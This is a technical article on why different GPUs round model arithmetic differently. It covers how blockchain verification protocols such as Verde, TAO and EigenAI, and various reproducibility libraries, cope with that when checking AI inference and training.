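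Blockchain consensus works only if honest machines always get the same answer, and two GPUs may not. For the same tensor-core sum, an A100 can return 1 and an H100 can return 1 + 2⁻²³. Stored as FP32, these are 3f800000 and 3f800001 in hexadecimal, which differ only in the last bit. Hashes of the two results don't show how close the numbers are. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the byte 00000000 (in binary) into a 64-digit code that begins 6e340b9c, and the byte 00000001 into one that begins 4bf5122f.

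If two machines' hashes differ, the hashes alone don't show whether the machines rounded differently or one of them ran a cheaper model. Many networks hold a deposit from each operator and confiscate it if the operator's results don't match (slashing). A majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because if most operators use A100s, an honest operator whose H100 rounds differently is outvoted and loses the deposit.

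Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, measured how often this would happen. They ran the same language-model requests on A100s and H100s, and the logits differed by about 10⁻⁷, roughly the spacing of FP32 numbers near 1. The hashes covered the logits as well as the text, and none of them matched. The text itself was probably almost always the same, because by the formula of Cooper and colleagues, a difference that small would change about one token in 200 million.

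### How ordinary blockchains avoid rounding

Ethereum has no floating-point arithmetic. Its programs work with 256-bit whole numbers, and *Ethereum VM (EVM) Opcodes and Instruction Reference* lists only integer versions of division. Programs handle fractions by counting in small units. For example, an amount of ether, the network's currency, is a whole number of billionths of a billionth of an ether. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

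Some other chains use program formats that include floating-point numbers. Each program runs in a single thread and fixes the order of addition itself, so differences come mainly from details such as the rounding mode and the bits that represent NaN ("not a number", the result of dividing zero by zero). Stellar's *Contract Rust Dialect* bans floating-point code, and the network rejects any contract that contains it. The document describes forcing identical behaviour as possible in theory, but difficult, resource-intensive or error-prone on some systems.

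Solana permits some floating-point operations but runs them in software. According to Solana's *Limitations*, multiplying two FP32 numbers takes 176 instructions, compared with 8 for whole numbers, and dividing them takes 219, compared with 9. Stellar and other chains use WebAssembly, a portable program format. Rossberg (2025) announced that WebAssembly 3.0 specifies a "deterministic profile", which fixes a single result for every instruction whose result could otherwise vary, and gave blockchains as one reason for it.

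None of this helps much with a large AI model, which would be far too slow without a GPU's parallel threads and tensor cores. Integer arithmetic is more promising. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes language models that run entirely on integers, so that any machine can compute any layer without changing the final hash. But converting a model to integers changes it, so providers who want to run the original have to deal with floating-point differences some other way.

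### Verde: finding the first difference

If two providers start from the same data and get different results, there must be a first step at which they differ. In refereed delegation, a referee with little computing power recomputes that one step to see who got it wrong. This gives the correct result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be honest.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to neural networks. Suppose two providers train the same model for 8,000 steps, and each saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the optimizer's state (the running averages that guide each update). A dispute then goes like this:

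1. Each provider sends the referee a hash of its final checkpoint. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each provider sends the hashes of all 20 checkpoints, which are 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first pair that differs, say at step 3,200. The providers still agreed at step 2,800, so they diverged somewhere in between.
3. Both providers rerun those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. The referee again finds the first difference, and the providers rerun 20 steps, this time saving every one. The dispute is now about a single training step.
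4. Each provider sends a list of hashes for that step, one for every operation in it. Each hash covers the type of operation, its inputs and its outputs. The referee checks that the list combines into the checkpoint hash that the provider sent earlier, so a provider can't switch to a different story at this point.
5. The referee finds the first operation for which the hashes differ and asks both providers for the details.
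6. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a hash that both had already accepted. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

In this example, each provider reruns 421 steps, or 5.3% of the training. Saving 100 checkpoints instead of 20 would reduce this to about 1% but take more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights alone would take a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes. A common optimizer's state is twice the size of the weights, so full checkpoints would take about three times as much storage. The referee does little work because a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

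The procedure goes wrong if two honest providers use different GPUs. Their results would probably diverge at one of the first matrix multiplications, and the referee's result could match at most one of them. Arun and colleagues therefore require all parties to use RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs add in the same order. The table shows how much longer models took with RepOps than with standard PyTorch, both in FP32.

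| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

At least two providers have to do the work, so running the smaller Llama on A100s takes about 3.2 times as much compute as a single ordinary run. The worst case in the table, training it on T4s, takes 9.5 times as much. Cryptographic proofs need no second provider, but they take at least 10,000 times as much compute as the original computation. Most language models run in BF16 on tensor cores, which is much faster than FP32, so the overhead compared with normal service is higher than the table shows.

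The 2025 version of RepOps worked only in FP32 and on one GPU at a time. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, reported in April 2026 that it had since cut the overhead of reproducible execution threefold and could split models of up to 72 billion parameters.

If all the providers collude, or share a fault because they rent from the same data centre, the referee will accept a wrong result. A smart contract on Ethereum can't easily act as referee, because it would have to recompute a floating-point operation and Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

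### TAO: accepting results that are close enough

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets providers keep their usual GPUs and kernels, and checks whether results are close enough. A provider runs the model and publishes a hash of the result, which becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenger reruns the model and compares the results. If they differ by more than the allowed amount, the provider divides the model's operations into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose outputs are too far apart. They repeat this within that part until one operation is left.

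The protocol has two tests for that operation. One uses a theoretical limit on rounding error. In FP32, a single addition can be wrong by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its result. For a sum of n numbers, which takes k = n − 1 additions, the total error is at most

ku / (1 − ku) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

For 4,096 numbers, the first factor is about 0.00024. This limit is very loose because it allows for every rounding error having the same sign. Yao and colleagues also use a tighter limit, which assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero. It replaces the first factor with about 4u√k, or 0.000015. Under that assumption, honestly computed results stay within the tighter limit at least 99.93% of the time.

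The other test uses thresholds based on measurements. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and compared the outputs of every operation between four NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 6000). They recorded the distribution of the differences, including the median and the maximum, and set each percentile's threshold at three times its highest recorded value. A provider therefore can't shift every number by as much as the largest difference measured between GPUs, because the median difference would exceed its threshold. For language models, these thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical limits.

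If the output breaks the theoretical limit, the provider loses. If it doesn't, a committee recomputes the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured thresholds. The committee's test is tighter, but it depends on most members being honest.

To test whether a dishonest provider could exploit the tolerance, Yao and colleagues added small errors throughout each model. They chose the errors to push the model towards a particular wrong answer while staying within the limits. The table shows how often this worked, with ranges covering five groups of targets, from the easiest fifth to the hardest.

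| Limit on errors | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, all errors in one direction | 15% to 59% | 0% | 6% to 13% |
| Theoretical, errors average out | 0% | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are only limited evidence that language models resist the attack, because the target was a randomly chosen token from each group, not the runner-up. The reported figures imply that Qwen's targets typically started 18 or more logits behind the top token. The failed attacks narrowed the gap by about 0.8 logits on average, or about 2 when the thresholds were three times as wide. Extrapolation from the models that Cooper and colleagues measured suggests that the top two tokens might be less than 0.8 logits apart at 5% to 14% of positions. A dishonest provider who only wanted to swap in the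 second choice occasionally might therefore succeed. Yao and colleagues didn't test this, and two similar tokens may be harder to push apart than two unrelated ones.

Honest machines can also choose different tokens when the leading logits are nearly tied. Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed tie-break rule, such as taking the alphabetically first token whenever the leading logits are within a set margin of each other. But machines can then disagree about whether the rule applies. With a margin of 0.1, one machine may compute a gap of 0.0999 and apply the rule, while another computes 0.1001 and doesn't. Gaps near 0.1 are about as common as gaps near zero, so the rule on its own would mostly move the disagreements to other tokens.

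In 1,000 honest runs, the measured thresholds never raised a false alarm. That is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would matter on a busy network. Yao and colleagues' own formula for penalties shows why. Let d be the chance that a cheating provider is caught and e the chance that an honest one is punished. To make honesty pay, the penalty must be larger than

(money saved by cheating) / (d − e)

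If cheating saves $1 and cheats lose their deposits 5% of the time (d), a penalty above $20 is enough to deter cheating, provided honest providers never lose theirs (e = 0). If e is 4%, the penalty must exceed $100. If e is 5%, no penalty works, because honest providers lose their deposits as often as cheats do. Exact hash comparison between A100s and H100s is the most extreme case of this problem.

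TAO adds little overhead. Its software settings slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. In a dispute, the challenger did extra computation equal to 0.39 to 1.24 passes through the model, depending on the model and on where its heavy operations were. The messages on an Ethereum test network used about 2 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, or roughly a hundred times the basic charge for a transaction.

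These results come from only four GPUs, all NVIDIA models, running in FP32 with TF32 switched off. The theoretical limits assume that chips round to the nearest value, which NVIDIA's tensor cores don't do, so the limits wouldn't directly cover a typical BF16 model. Outputs from a new chip or kernel library that works correctly may also exceed the measured thresholds, which someone would then have to recalibrate.

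### EigenAI: one type of chip

EigenAI, a service from Eigen Labs, can compare outputs exactly and still use fast kernels because it requires providers and checkers to use the same GPU model. Alves and colleagues built it on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. They fixed the versions of all the software and wrote kernels that always add numbers in the same order. If someone challenges a result, a committee reruns the request and votes on whether the new output matches the original byte for byte. The provider keeps its deposit if at least two thirds vote that the outputs match.

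Alves and colleagues tested the system on two separate H100 machines with 1,000 summarisation, reasoning and programming prompts. All 10,000 runs gave matching hashes, and the system added 1.8% to latency. The results still matched when the team ran other work on the GPUs or changed the batch size by up to 20%. Batch sizes on a busy server vary much more than that, so this is a fairly mild test of batch invariance.

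During testing, faulty memory made some results differ until the team turned on error correction. In a system that punishes every mismatch, an honest operator could lose its deposit because of one bad memory chip.

EigenCloud's technical paper attributes most of the difference between GPU architectures to software scheduling and lists portability as future work. The company's announcement, *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, goes further and says engineers can't get around the mismatch between A100s and H100s because "It's physics." Tensor cores do differ in their circuits, but RepOps shows that software can produce identical bits on different GPUs by giving up some speed. Requiring one chip type is therefore a choice in favour of speed, and it has serious drawbacks for an open network.

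Owners of other GPUs can neither earn money nor check results. Gensyn's *Verde*, a company post about the protocol, describes the opposite aim of a market open to everything from data centres to MacBooks. Alves and colleagues plan a separate pool of checkers for each GPU type, but smaller pools are easier to take over. If A100 owners hold 10% of the network's deposits, anyone with 7% of the network's deposits could control two thirds of the votes on A100 results. Once a GPU model goes out of use, nobody can recheck its results.

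Cankaya offers a partial solution with software that reproduces the arithmetic of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary processor. Cankaya validated it on a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B. Checkers could use it to verify an H100's work without owning one. Emulation is presumably far slower than the GPU, so it would suit a referee who recomputes one disputed operation better than a committee that reruns whole requests.

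### What carries over to evaluation

Comparing hashes shows only whether two results are identical, so it can't distinguish a rounding difference of 10⁻⁷ from a forged answer. Evaluation scores, however, only have to agree within their measurement error. For example, refusal rates of 79.3% and 78.8% agree if each has a standard error of 1.4 points.

A blockchain needs one exact result because every later block builds on it. Two machines with different states would reject each other's next blocks. In most evaluations, the questions are separate, so a changed answer to one doesn't affect the next. Some AI marketplaces don't need consensus either. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes one that settles each job separately and therefore needs "only honesty in expectation", meaning that cheating has to be unprofitable on average.

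Evaluators also have no reason to copy the one-chip rule. If a safety result appears only on H100s, readers need to know, and they will find out only if someone repeats the test on other hardware.

Hashes are still useful for checking an evaluation's inputs. Copying a file involves no rounding, so two laboratories that claim to use the same weights, prompts and settings should get identical hashes. Comparing hashes would have exposed the changing date in Llama 3.2's prompt template before either machine ran the model.

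The search for the first difference also carries over, but with TAO's tolerance rather than Verde's exact comparison. Suppose two laboratories get refusal rates three points apart and compare their models' internal numbers layer by layer. An exact comparison would stop at an early matrix multiplication, where rounding alone already makes the numbers differ. With a tolerance, the laboratories could ignore those differences and find the first place where the numbers differ by more than rounding can explain, perhaps because of a wrong setting or a faulty kernel.

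How much of this suspicion applies to AI results depends on who ran the test. Researchers who repeat a colleague's experiment usually assume good faith. Like a paid computing provider, a company whose product launch depends on a safety score has a motive to cheat, and it could blame a mismatch on rounding. Cankaya makes the same point about AI agreements between rival countries, where unexplained numerical noise gives a cheating party plausible deniability.

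Identical output matters most when a single answer decides an outcome. EigenCloud gives the example of a bet on the prediction market Polymarket about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, wore a suit. The bet drew over $200 million in trading and ended in accusations that the judging was arbitrary. If an AI model had settled it, everyone who reran the model would have needed to get the same verdict.

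Bitwise reproducibility can guarantee the same verdict on every rerun, but it can't make the verdict less arbitrary. If "yes" and "no" are almost tied, an H100 may always answer "yes" and an A100 always "no". In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville acknowledge this limit in Gensyn's own product, which issues a receipt with each output so that others can check it by rerunning the job. The receipt shows which model and inputs produced the output, but not whether the model is correct or a benchmark is well designed.

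## Methods that make different machines compute the same bits

Several methods reduce or eliminate the differences between machines' results. The weakest make the differences small enough that they rarely change the text a model generates, while the strongest produce identical bits on chips from different manufacturers.

### Higher precision

Running a whole model in FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller, but according to Yuan and colleagues it takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. They developed LayerCast to avoid some of this overhead. It stores the weights of the linear layers in BF16, converts them to FP32 just before each matrix multiplication, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. These multiplications make up most of a model's computation. The conversion is exact because every BF16 number is also an FP32 number. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

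With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged when Yuan and colleagues changed the GPU configuration or batch size in tests on L40S and A100 GPUs. But LayerCast doesn't fix the order of addition, because it passes the FP32 numbers to cuBLAS, which still selects different kernels for different chips and batch sizes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that higher precision offers no theoretical guarantee.

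Cooper and colleagues found that, between two types of GPU, the gap between the two leading logits typically changed by 0.063 in ordinary BF16 but by only 0.00002 to 0.00004 with LayerCast. By their formula for small gaps, roughly one token in a million would change instead of one in 300. That may be enough for an evaluator who wants to compare texts or scores, but it would be almost no help to a blockchain that hashes the logits, because the logits still rarely match exactly.

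LayerCast is also slower than it needs to be. When a model generates text, the GPU spends much of its time reading weights from memory. LayerCast writes a temporary FP32 copy of each weight matrix and then reads that copy, so it saves storage space but not reading time.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels produce the same bits for a request no matter how busy the server is. Thinking Machines describes how to do this for the three kinds of language model operations that add up long lists of numbers.

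Normalization, which rescales the numbers for each token, is the easiest operation to make reproducible. The kernel assigns each token's numbers to one core, which computes the whole sum. When the batch has few tokens, some cores are idle, but the operation is short in that case.

For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to compile one kernel and use it for every batch size. This rules out split-K for small batches, as well as switching to a smaller tensor-core instruction, which may add in a different order. Thinking Machines' matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS with this approach.

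Attention is harder because one request can have many earlier tokens, and processing them all on a single core would be slow. For a request with 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might give 250 to each of four cores when the server is quiet and 500 to each of two cores when it is busy, so the sums are grouped differently. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the parts instead of the number of parts. With a size of 256, the kernel always uses three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing. The server also has to store the new tokens alongside the old ones before the kernel starts, so that the boundaries between parts don't depend on how many tokens the server had already processed.

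The 20% figure often quoted for the slowdown from determinism covers only the matrix multiplications. In a Thinking Machines test of 1,000 requests on a single-GPU server, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42, about 62% longer than ordinary vLLM. The company had made little effort to optimize its deterministic code.

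In an experiment in *LLM-42*, a single request that needed deterministic output forced a shared server to run the whole batch through slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes generating text with the usual fast kernels and periodically checking it against a deterministic replay. If the two disagree, the server goes back and corrects the text. Only the requests that need determinism incur the overhead of the checks.

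More recent work suggests that most of the slowdown is avoidable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of open Chinese models, describes two attention kernels. One processes each request on a single core. The other spreads a request over several cores, and the server uses it for the last few requests in a round of work, when many cores would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek's engineers designed the second kernel to add numbers in the same order as the first, so both produce the same bits. They also replaced cuBLAS with their own library, DeepGEMM, and gave up split-K in most cases. They report that batch-invariant attention adds negligible overhead and that their matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major cases.

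*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the bits change only because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. The server can therefore keep using fast kernels if it stops choosing among them according to the batch. The paper's software analyses the selection rules, finds the smallest set of values that it must hold constant, and picks the fastest constants for the expected traffic. For one attention library, the rules involve 8,076 intermediate values, and fixing three of them is enough.

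They tested two models on four H100s with vLLM and with SGLang, another serving program. Compared with the standard settings, Detent took 4% to 17% longer per token, and the deterministic modes built into the two programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Constants tuned for one kind of workload can make another run up to 4.17 times slower. The constants can also affect the bits, so two operators who tune Detent for different customers may get different results on identical GPUs. An evaluator who wants others to reproduce the exact output would have to publish the constants with it.

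None of these methods gives the same bits on different types of chip. A batch-invariant kernel that uses tensor cores can give different results on an A100 and an H100 because their tensor cores do arithmetic differently. Detent's analysis applies only to one deployment, with one GPU type and one version of the serving software. Thinking Machines also note that a different GPU or PyTorch version may return different values. Xu and Chen found the same limit when they compared two GPUs using a batch-invariant server.

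### Fixing the order in the compiler

Programmers who write GPU kernels in a language such as Triton do not usually specify the order in which numbers are added. The compiler decides which thread holds which numbers, and that arrangement determines the order. When an autotuner tries hundreds of arrangements and picks the fastest, its choice therefore also affects how the sum is rounded.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, changed Triton's compiler so that the order no longer depends on the arrangement. It adds neighbouring numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on:

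((a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄)) + ((a₅ + a₆) + (a₇ + a₈))

This order still lets threads work in parallel, because all four of the innermost additions can happen at once. Once the order is fixed, the compiler can move numbers between threads purely for speed. In 19 of 27 tests on NVIDIA's H100 and GB300, the kernel ran within 10% of the speed it reached when the compiler could choose any order. On the H100, six of ten kernels matched or beat that speed. On the GB300, all but one were slower, and the slowest reached 57% of its unrestricted speed.

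Models also multiply matrices, in addition to computing these pairwise sums. For matrix multiplication on tensor cores, Yang and colleagues worked out the order in which cuBLAS adds the products and wrote Triton kernels that reproduce its sums. They found the order by using a large number and its negative, much as Xie and colleagues did for the tensor cores themselves. On a GB300, for example, this method showed that cuBLAS had divided a sum of 576 products into three parts of 192.

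The new kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on all but 60 of 110,813 randomly chosen FP16 matrix shapes. The 60 mismatches came from a bug in cuBLAS, which leaves out the last few terms of some very long sums. With matrices full of ones, a sum that should have been 8,648 came out as 8,640. PyTorch's standard matrix multiplication doesn't use the faulty routine, so few users have probably encountered the bug. But this 0.09% error is smaller than the largest rounding error of a single BF16 number, so it could pass as rounding in a check with a loose tolerance.

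For large multiplications, the kernels that match cuBLAS bit for bit ran at 56% to 93% of its speed. Triton kernels free to use any order of operations ran at 61% to 88%, so most of the slowdown comes from not using NVIDIA's optimized library rather than from fixing the order.

Yang and colleagues also wrote a program that checks whether two compiled kernels must give the same bits. Across 51,152 compiled versions of kernels on the GB300, it never classified two kernels as equivalent when their outputs differed. It is conservative, so it sometimes classifies kernels as different when their outputs match. A second version handles AMD code. An autotuner can use the program to search only among kernels that give the same bits.

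In principle, two machines that follow the same written description of a sum should get the same result, but Yang and colleagues did not test this across different machines. The H100 and the B200 plausibly would, because their tensor cores use the same arithmetic for 16-bit inputs, but an A100 would still truncate differently. The description treats the products within one tensor-core instruction as if the chip added them exactly, which is harmless when both kernels run on the same chip but not when the chips truncate at different places. Yang and colleagues cover attention only in theory.

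DeepSeek takes a similar approach with another kernel language, TileLang. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the TileLang compiler by default leaves out approximations that would change the numbers, but programmers can turn them on. They can also fix the data layout so that a TileLang kernel gives the same bits as a hand-written one.

### The same bits on different NVIDIA GPUs

ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues released in September 2026, produces identical results on different generations of GPU by avoiding tensor cores. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in BF16 and computes in FP32, but it replaces cuBLAS with kernels that follow four rules. Cooper and colleagues tested each rule by switching it off.

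1. **Use only standard arithmetic.** Every step is a fused multiply-add on the GPU's ordinary cores, which follow IEEE 754. With this rule, an A100, an L40S and an H100 gave the same bits for all nine matrix shapes in the test. When the kernels used tensor cores in TF32 instead, the three GPUs did not all agree on any shape. The A100 and L40S still matched each other, because they run the same tensor-core instruction.
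2. **Never autotune.** The shape of the matrices alone determines the kernel's settings. When each GPU chose its own settings, the results matched on only seven of the nine shapes. Most of the settings, such as the tile width, didn't affect the bits. The important one was the number of parts into which the kernel split each sum.
3. **Split sums in a fixed way.** The number of parts depends only on the length of the sum, and a second kernel adds the subtotals in a fixed order. A common alternative is to choose the number of parts to suit the number of cores, which for one shape meant two parts on the A100, eight on the L40S and sixteen on the H100. Another is to combine the subtotals by atomic addition. On five of the six shapes tested, that gave 50 different results in 50 runs on each GPU.
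4. **Ignore the batch size.** For batches of up to 64 rows, neither the settings nor the split depends on the number of rows. At 65 rows the kernel switches to settings meant for reading long prompts, and the bits change.

The rules differ greatly in how they affect speed. With standard arithmetic, the multiplications took 2.4 times as long as with TF32 for typical text generation and 5.6 times as long for reading prompts. Fixed settings were typically 1.4% slower than the best settings found, and 22% slower in the worst case. Adding subtotals in a fixed order was about 4% faster than atomic addition.

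Cooper and colleagues also ran the complete ReproFuse kernels on the seven matrix multiplications they used to test cuBLAS. The A100, L40S and H100 produced identical bits for all seven, whereas LayerCast's method, which relies on cuBLAS, never gave the same bits on all three GPUs.

ReproFuse was also faster than LayerCast in every test, by 1.17 to 1.43 times on the A100 and H100 and by 1.6 to 3.1 times on the L40S. It reads the weights from memory in BF16 and converts them inside the core, so it moves half as much data. The L40S gains most because its ordinary cores are fast but its memory is slow. With the tensor cores idle, the L40S is also faster than the much more expensive H100 on most layers when generating text in small batches. The speedups are relative to LayerCast, which is slower than ordinary BF16.

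The guarantee covers only the linear layers. Attention, normalization, position encoding and token selection still run on vLLM's standard FP32 kernels, which may differ between chips. To see whether this matters, Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four question sets. Their percentages correspond to 6,141 model-question pairs. In ordinary BF16, the text differed between at least two of the three GPUs for 4,808 pairs. It differed for nine pairs with LayerCast and for one with ReproFuse.

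In the remaining case, a maths question given to Qwen3-4B, two tokens tied exactly on the H100. On the other two GPUs, one token led by about four millionths. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel in the first layer, where the H100's result was off by about 0.00000006. The final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

ReproFuse makes the text match almost perfectly on all three GPUs, but the finished logits still differ in their bits. On the A100 and L40S, the gap between the two leading logits was identical at 98.4% of positions, and at essentially all of them for two of the three models. The gap on the H100 matched the other GPUs at only 9.6% of positions, so hashes of the logits would still differ between an H100 and an A100. The main thing ReproFuse still lacks is a fixed-order attention kernel.

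Cooper and colleagues argue that the same rules should work on any chip with correct IEEE 754 arithmetic, but they haven't tested them on other manufacturers' chips or on models split across several GPUs.

### The same bits across manufacturers

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, covers the whole model instead of only the linear layers. In its matrix multiplication, each number in the output is a separate sum, so different threads can compute different numbers in any order. Within each sum, a single thread adds the products in order from first to last, so neither the number of cores nor the number of rows in the batch affects the result.

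This leaves less work to do in parallel, which slows multiplication most when the matrices are small. In Arun and colleagues' 2025 tests, multiplying large matrices took about 35% longer than with NVIDIA's library on a T4 and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. For matrices only 256 numbers wide, it took about three times as long. The reproducible library also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine.

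The 2025 version ran on NVIDIA GPUs. By September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues had a version that also gave identical bits on Apple's GPUs and on ordinary processors of both common types, x86 and ARM. A fixed order of addition was not enough for this, and they had to settle three other matters:

- **Fused multiply-add.** RepOps never merges a multiplication with the addition that follows, so every chip rounds twice.
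- **Subnormal numbers.** Apple's GPUs replace these tiny numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors normally keep them. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere.
- **Random numbers.** An ordinary generator updates an internal state after each draw, so its output can depend on how the chip divides the work. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The thousandth number is then the same on every chip, whichever thread computes it.

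The rule for subnormal numbers shows the general approach. If one chip can't do something, all the others have to stop doing it too. Each new type of chip could therefore force a change in the rules, which would change the bits on every machine.

Two libraries can each guarantee identical bits across chips and still give different results from each other. ReproFuse always merges multiplication with addition and RepOps never does, so their results would differ for many sums even on the same GPU. Laboratories that want matching bits therefore have to use the same rules, which in practice means the same library and version. RepOps is Gensyn's proprietary software, which may limit how widely others adopt it.

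Of the floating-point methods here, RepOps has the broadest guarantee and is the most expensive. A full training run with it costs several times as much as one with ordinary software. Donaghy and colleagues do not list AMD's GPUs as supported hardware.

### Exact integer arithmetic

A language model can avoid rounding in its sums by using only whole numbers, as Ethereum's programs do. A chip can then split the additions across any number of threads, do them in any order, and still get the same totals. This is much simpler than making every chip add in the same order.

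*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* describes tritify, open-source software that converts existing models to exact integer arithmetic. It stores each weight as one of about 531,000 evenly spaced levels, which takes roughly 19 bits. As the model runs, the software scales the numbers that pass between layers to fit a fixed range and rounds them to integers by a fixed rule. It multiplies and adds them exactly in 64-bit arithmetic. For functions such as the exponential, it looks up the answer in a table that is the same on every machine.

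A half-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the same SHA-256 hash on an Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor, which have different instruction sets. The hash was also the same whether the software used one thread or all of them. Because the result doesn't depend on where each calculation runs either, tritify can divide a model among machines. It ran the 107-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air on three computers, none of which had enough memory for all the weights. The result matched a run on a single computer that loaded the weights from disk piece by piece.

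Converting the model to integers changes it slightly. In a test with 512 token positions, the integer and floating-point versions of the small Qwen model agreed on the most probable token at all but three, which were near-ties. This disagreement rate is about twice the one in 300 expected from switching GPUs in BF16, although three cases are too few for a precise comparison. At this rate, a 1,000-token text would almost certainly diverge from the original model's. Integer arithmetic therefore lets everyone reproduce the integer model's answers, but not those a laboratory has already published from the floating-point model.

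It is also slow. Processing those 512 tokens took 11.4 seconds with a model that is tiny by current standards. The developer doesn't claim that it is faster than floating-point software. GLM-4.5-Air took more than ten minutes to process a 21-token prompt and generate a seven-token answer, though much of that time may have gone into loading the model and sending data between the computers.

Tritify is not batch-invariant. It sets the scale for each block of numbers from the largest number in it, so adding another request can change the scale and therefore the rounding. Processing a prompt all at once can also give different bits from processing it one token at a time. Barry's detllm avoids this problem. It has produced the same hash for a small Qwen model on two generations of NVIDIA GPU and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors. Tritify's evidence for GPUs is limited to a single matrix multiplication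 on an Apple chip.

The speed problem may not be permanent. Tensor cores can multiply 8-bit integers, and integer sums are exact as long as they don't overflow, so software could use tensor cores without losing reproducibility. Donaghy and colleagues did this in part of their training run, and it was about 1.8 times as fast as RepOps in BF16.

### Repeatable scores and accurate scores

Identical bits make a benchmark score repeatable but not more accurate. Qwen3-4B's score of 93.93% on GSM8K with ReproFuse has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, however many GPUs reproduce it. Any fixed order of addition is also arbitrary. ReproFuse and LayerCast gave Llama 3.2 scores that differed by one or two questions per benchmark, and neither score was more correct. If Cooper and colleagues had split each sum into four parts instead of eight, they would probably have obtained slightly different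 but equally repeatable answers.

A serious mistake can be reproducible. An early version of tritify used the wrong value for a small constant in the normalization layers of OLMoE, a model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. This version agreed with the original model on only 45.5% of the choices of subnetwork. Yet when the developer ran it on six machines, including a MacBook, a cloud server and two Raspberry Pis, the hash matched the single-machine result, so only a comparison with the original model could reveal the mistake. Correcting the constant raised agreement to 99%.

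If a reproducible library doubles the running time, an evaluator could use the same computing time to test twice as many questions with ordinary software, which would reduce the standard error by about 29%. Testing more questions is usually the better choice, unless someone needs to replay a particular answer or check a provider.

### Guarantees and costs compared

The costs have different baselines, because the developers compared their methods with different software.

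| Method | Guarantee | Hardware tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | None for bits; text rarely differs | NVIDIA A100, L40S, H100 | 34% less memory than full FP32, but slower than ReproFuse |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Same bits for any batch, on one GPU type and software version | NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100 | 4% to 17% more time per token with Detent; 62% more in Thinking Machines' test |
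| Compiler enforcement | Same order of addition for every arrangement of threads; not tested across machines | NVIDIA H100 and GB300 | 19 of 27 kernels within 10% of unrestricted speed |
| ReproFuse | Same bits in the linear layers on different GPUs, for batches of up to 64 rows | NVIDIA A100, L40S, H100 | Multiplications take 2.4 to 5.6 times as long as in TF32; whole runs 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |
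| RepOps | Same bits for all operations, across manufacturers | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs; x86 and ARM processors | 58% to 218% more time to run Llama models in 2025 |
| Integer arithmetic (tritify) | Same bits on any supported machine, if the batching is the same | ARM and x86 processors; one multiplication on an Apple GPU | Changed 3 of 512 top tokens; 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with a very small model |

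## Reproducing and checking training runs across hardware

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a rounding difference in the first step can affect all the later ones. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions, so a rounding error in one answer has no effect on the next.

### What training adds

A training step has four parts:

1. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (the forward pass).
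2. The software works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error (the backward pass).
3. If several GPUs share the batch, the software adds their gradients together.
4. The optimizer uses the total to adjust the weights.

The forward pass has the same sources of rounding differences as text generation. The backward pass is more likely to use atomic additions, because many parts of the calculation contribute to the same gradient. Standard attention kernels, for example, sum some gradients in an unpredictable order unless the user turns on a deterministic mode.

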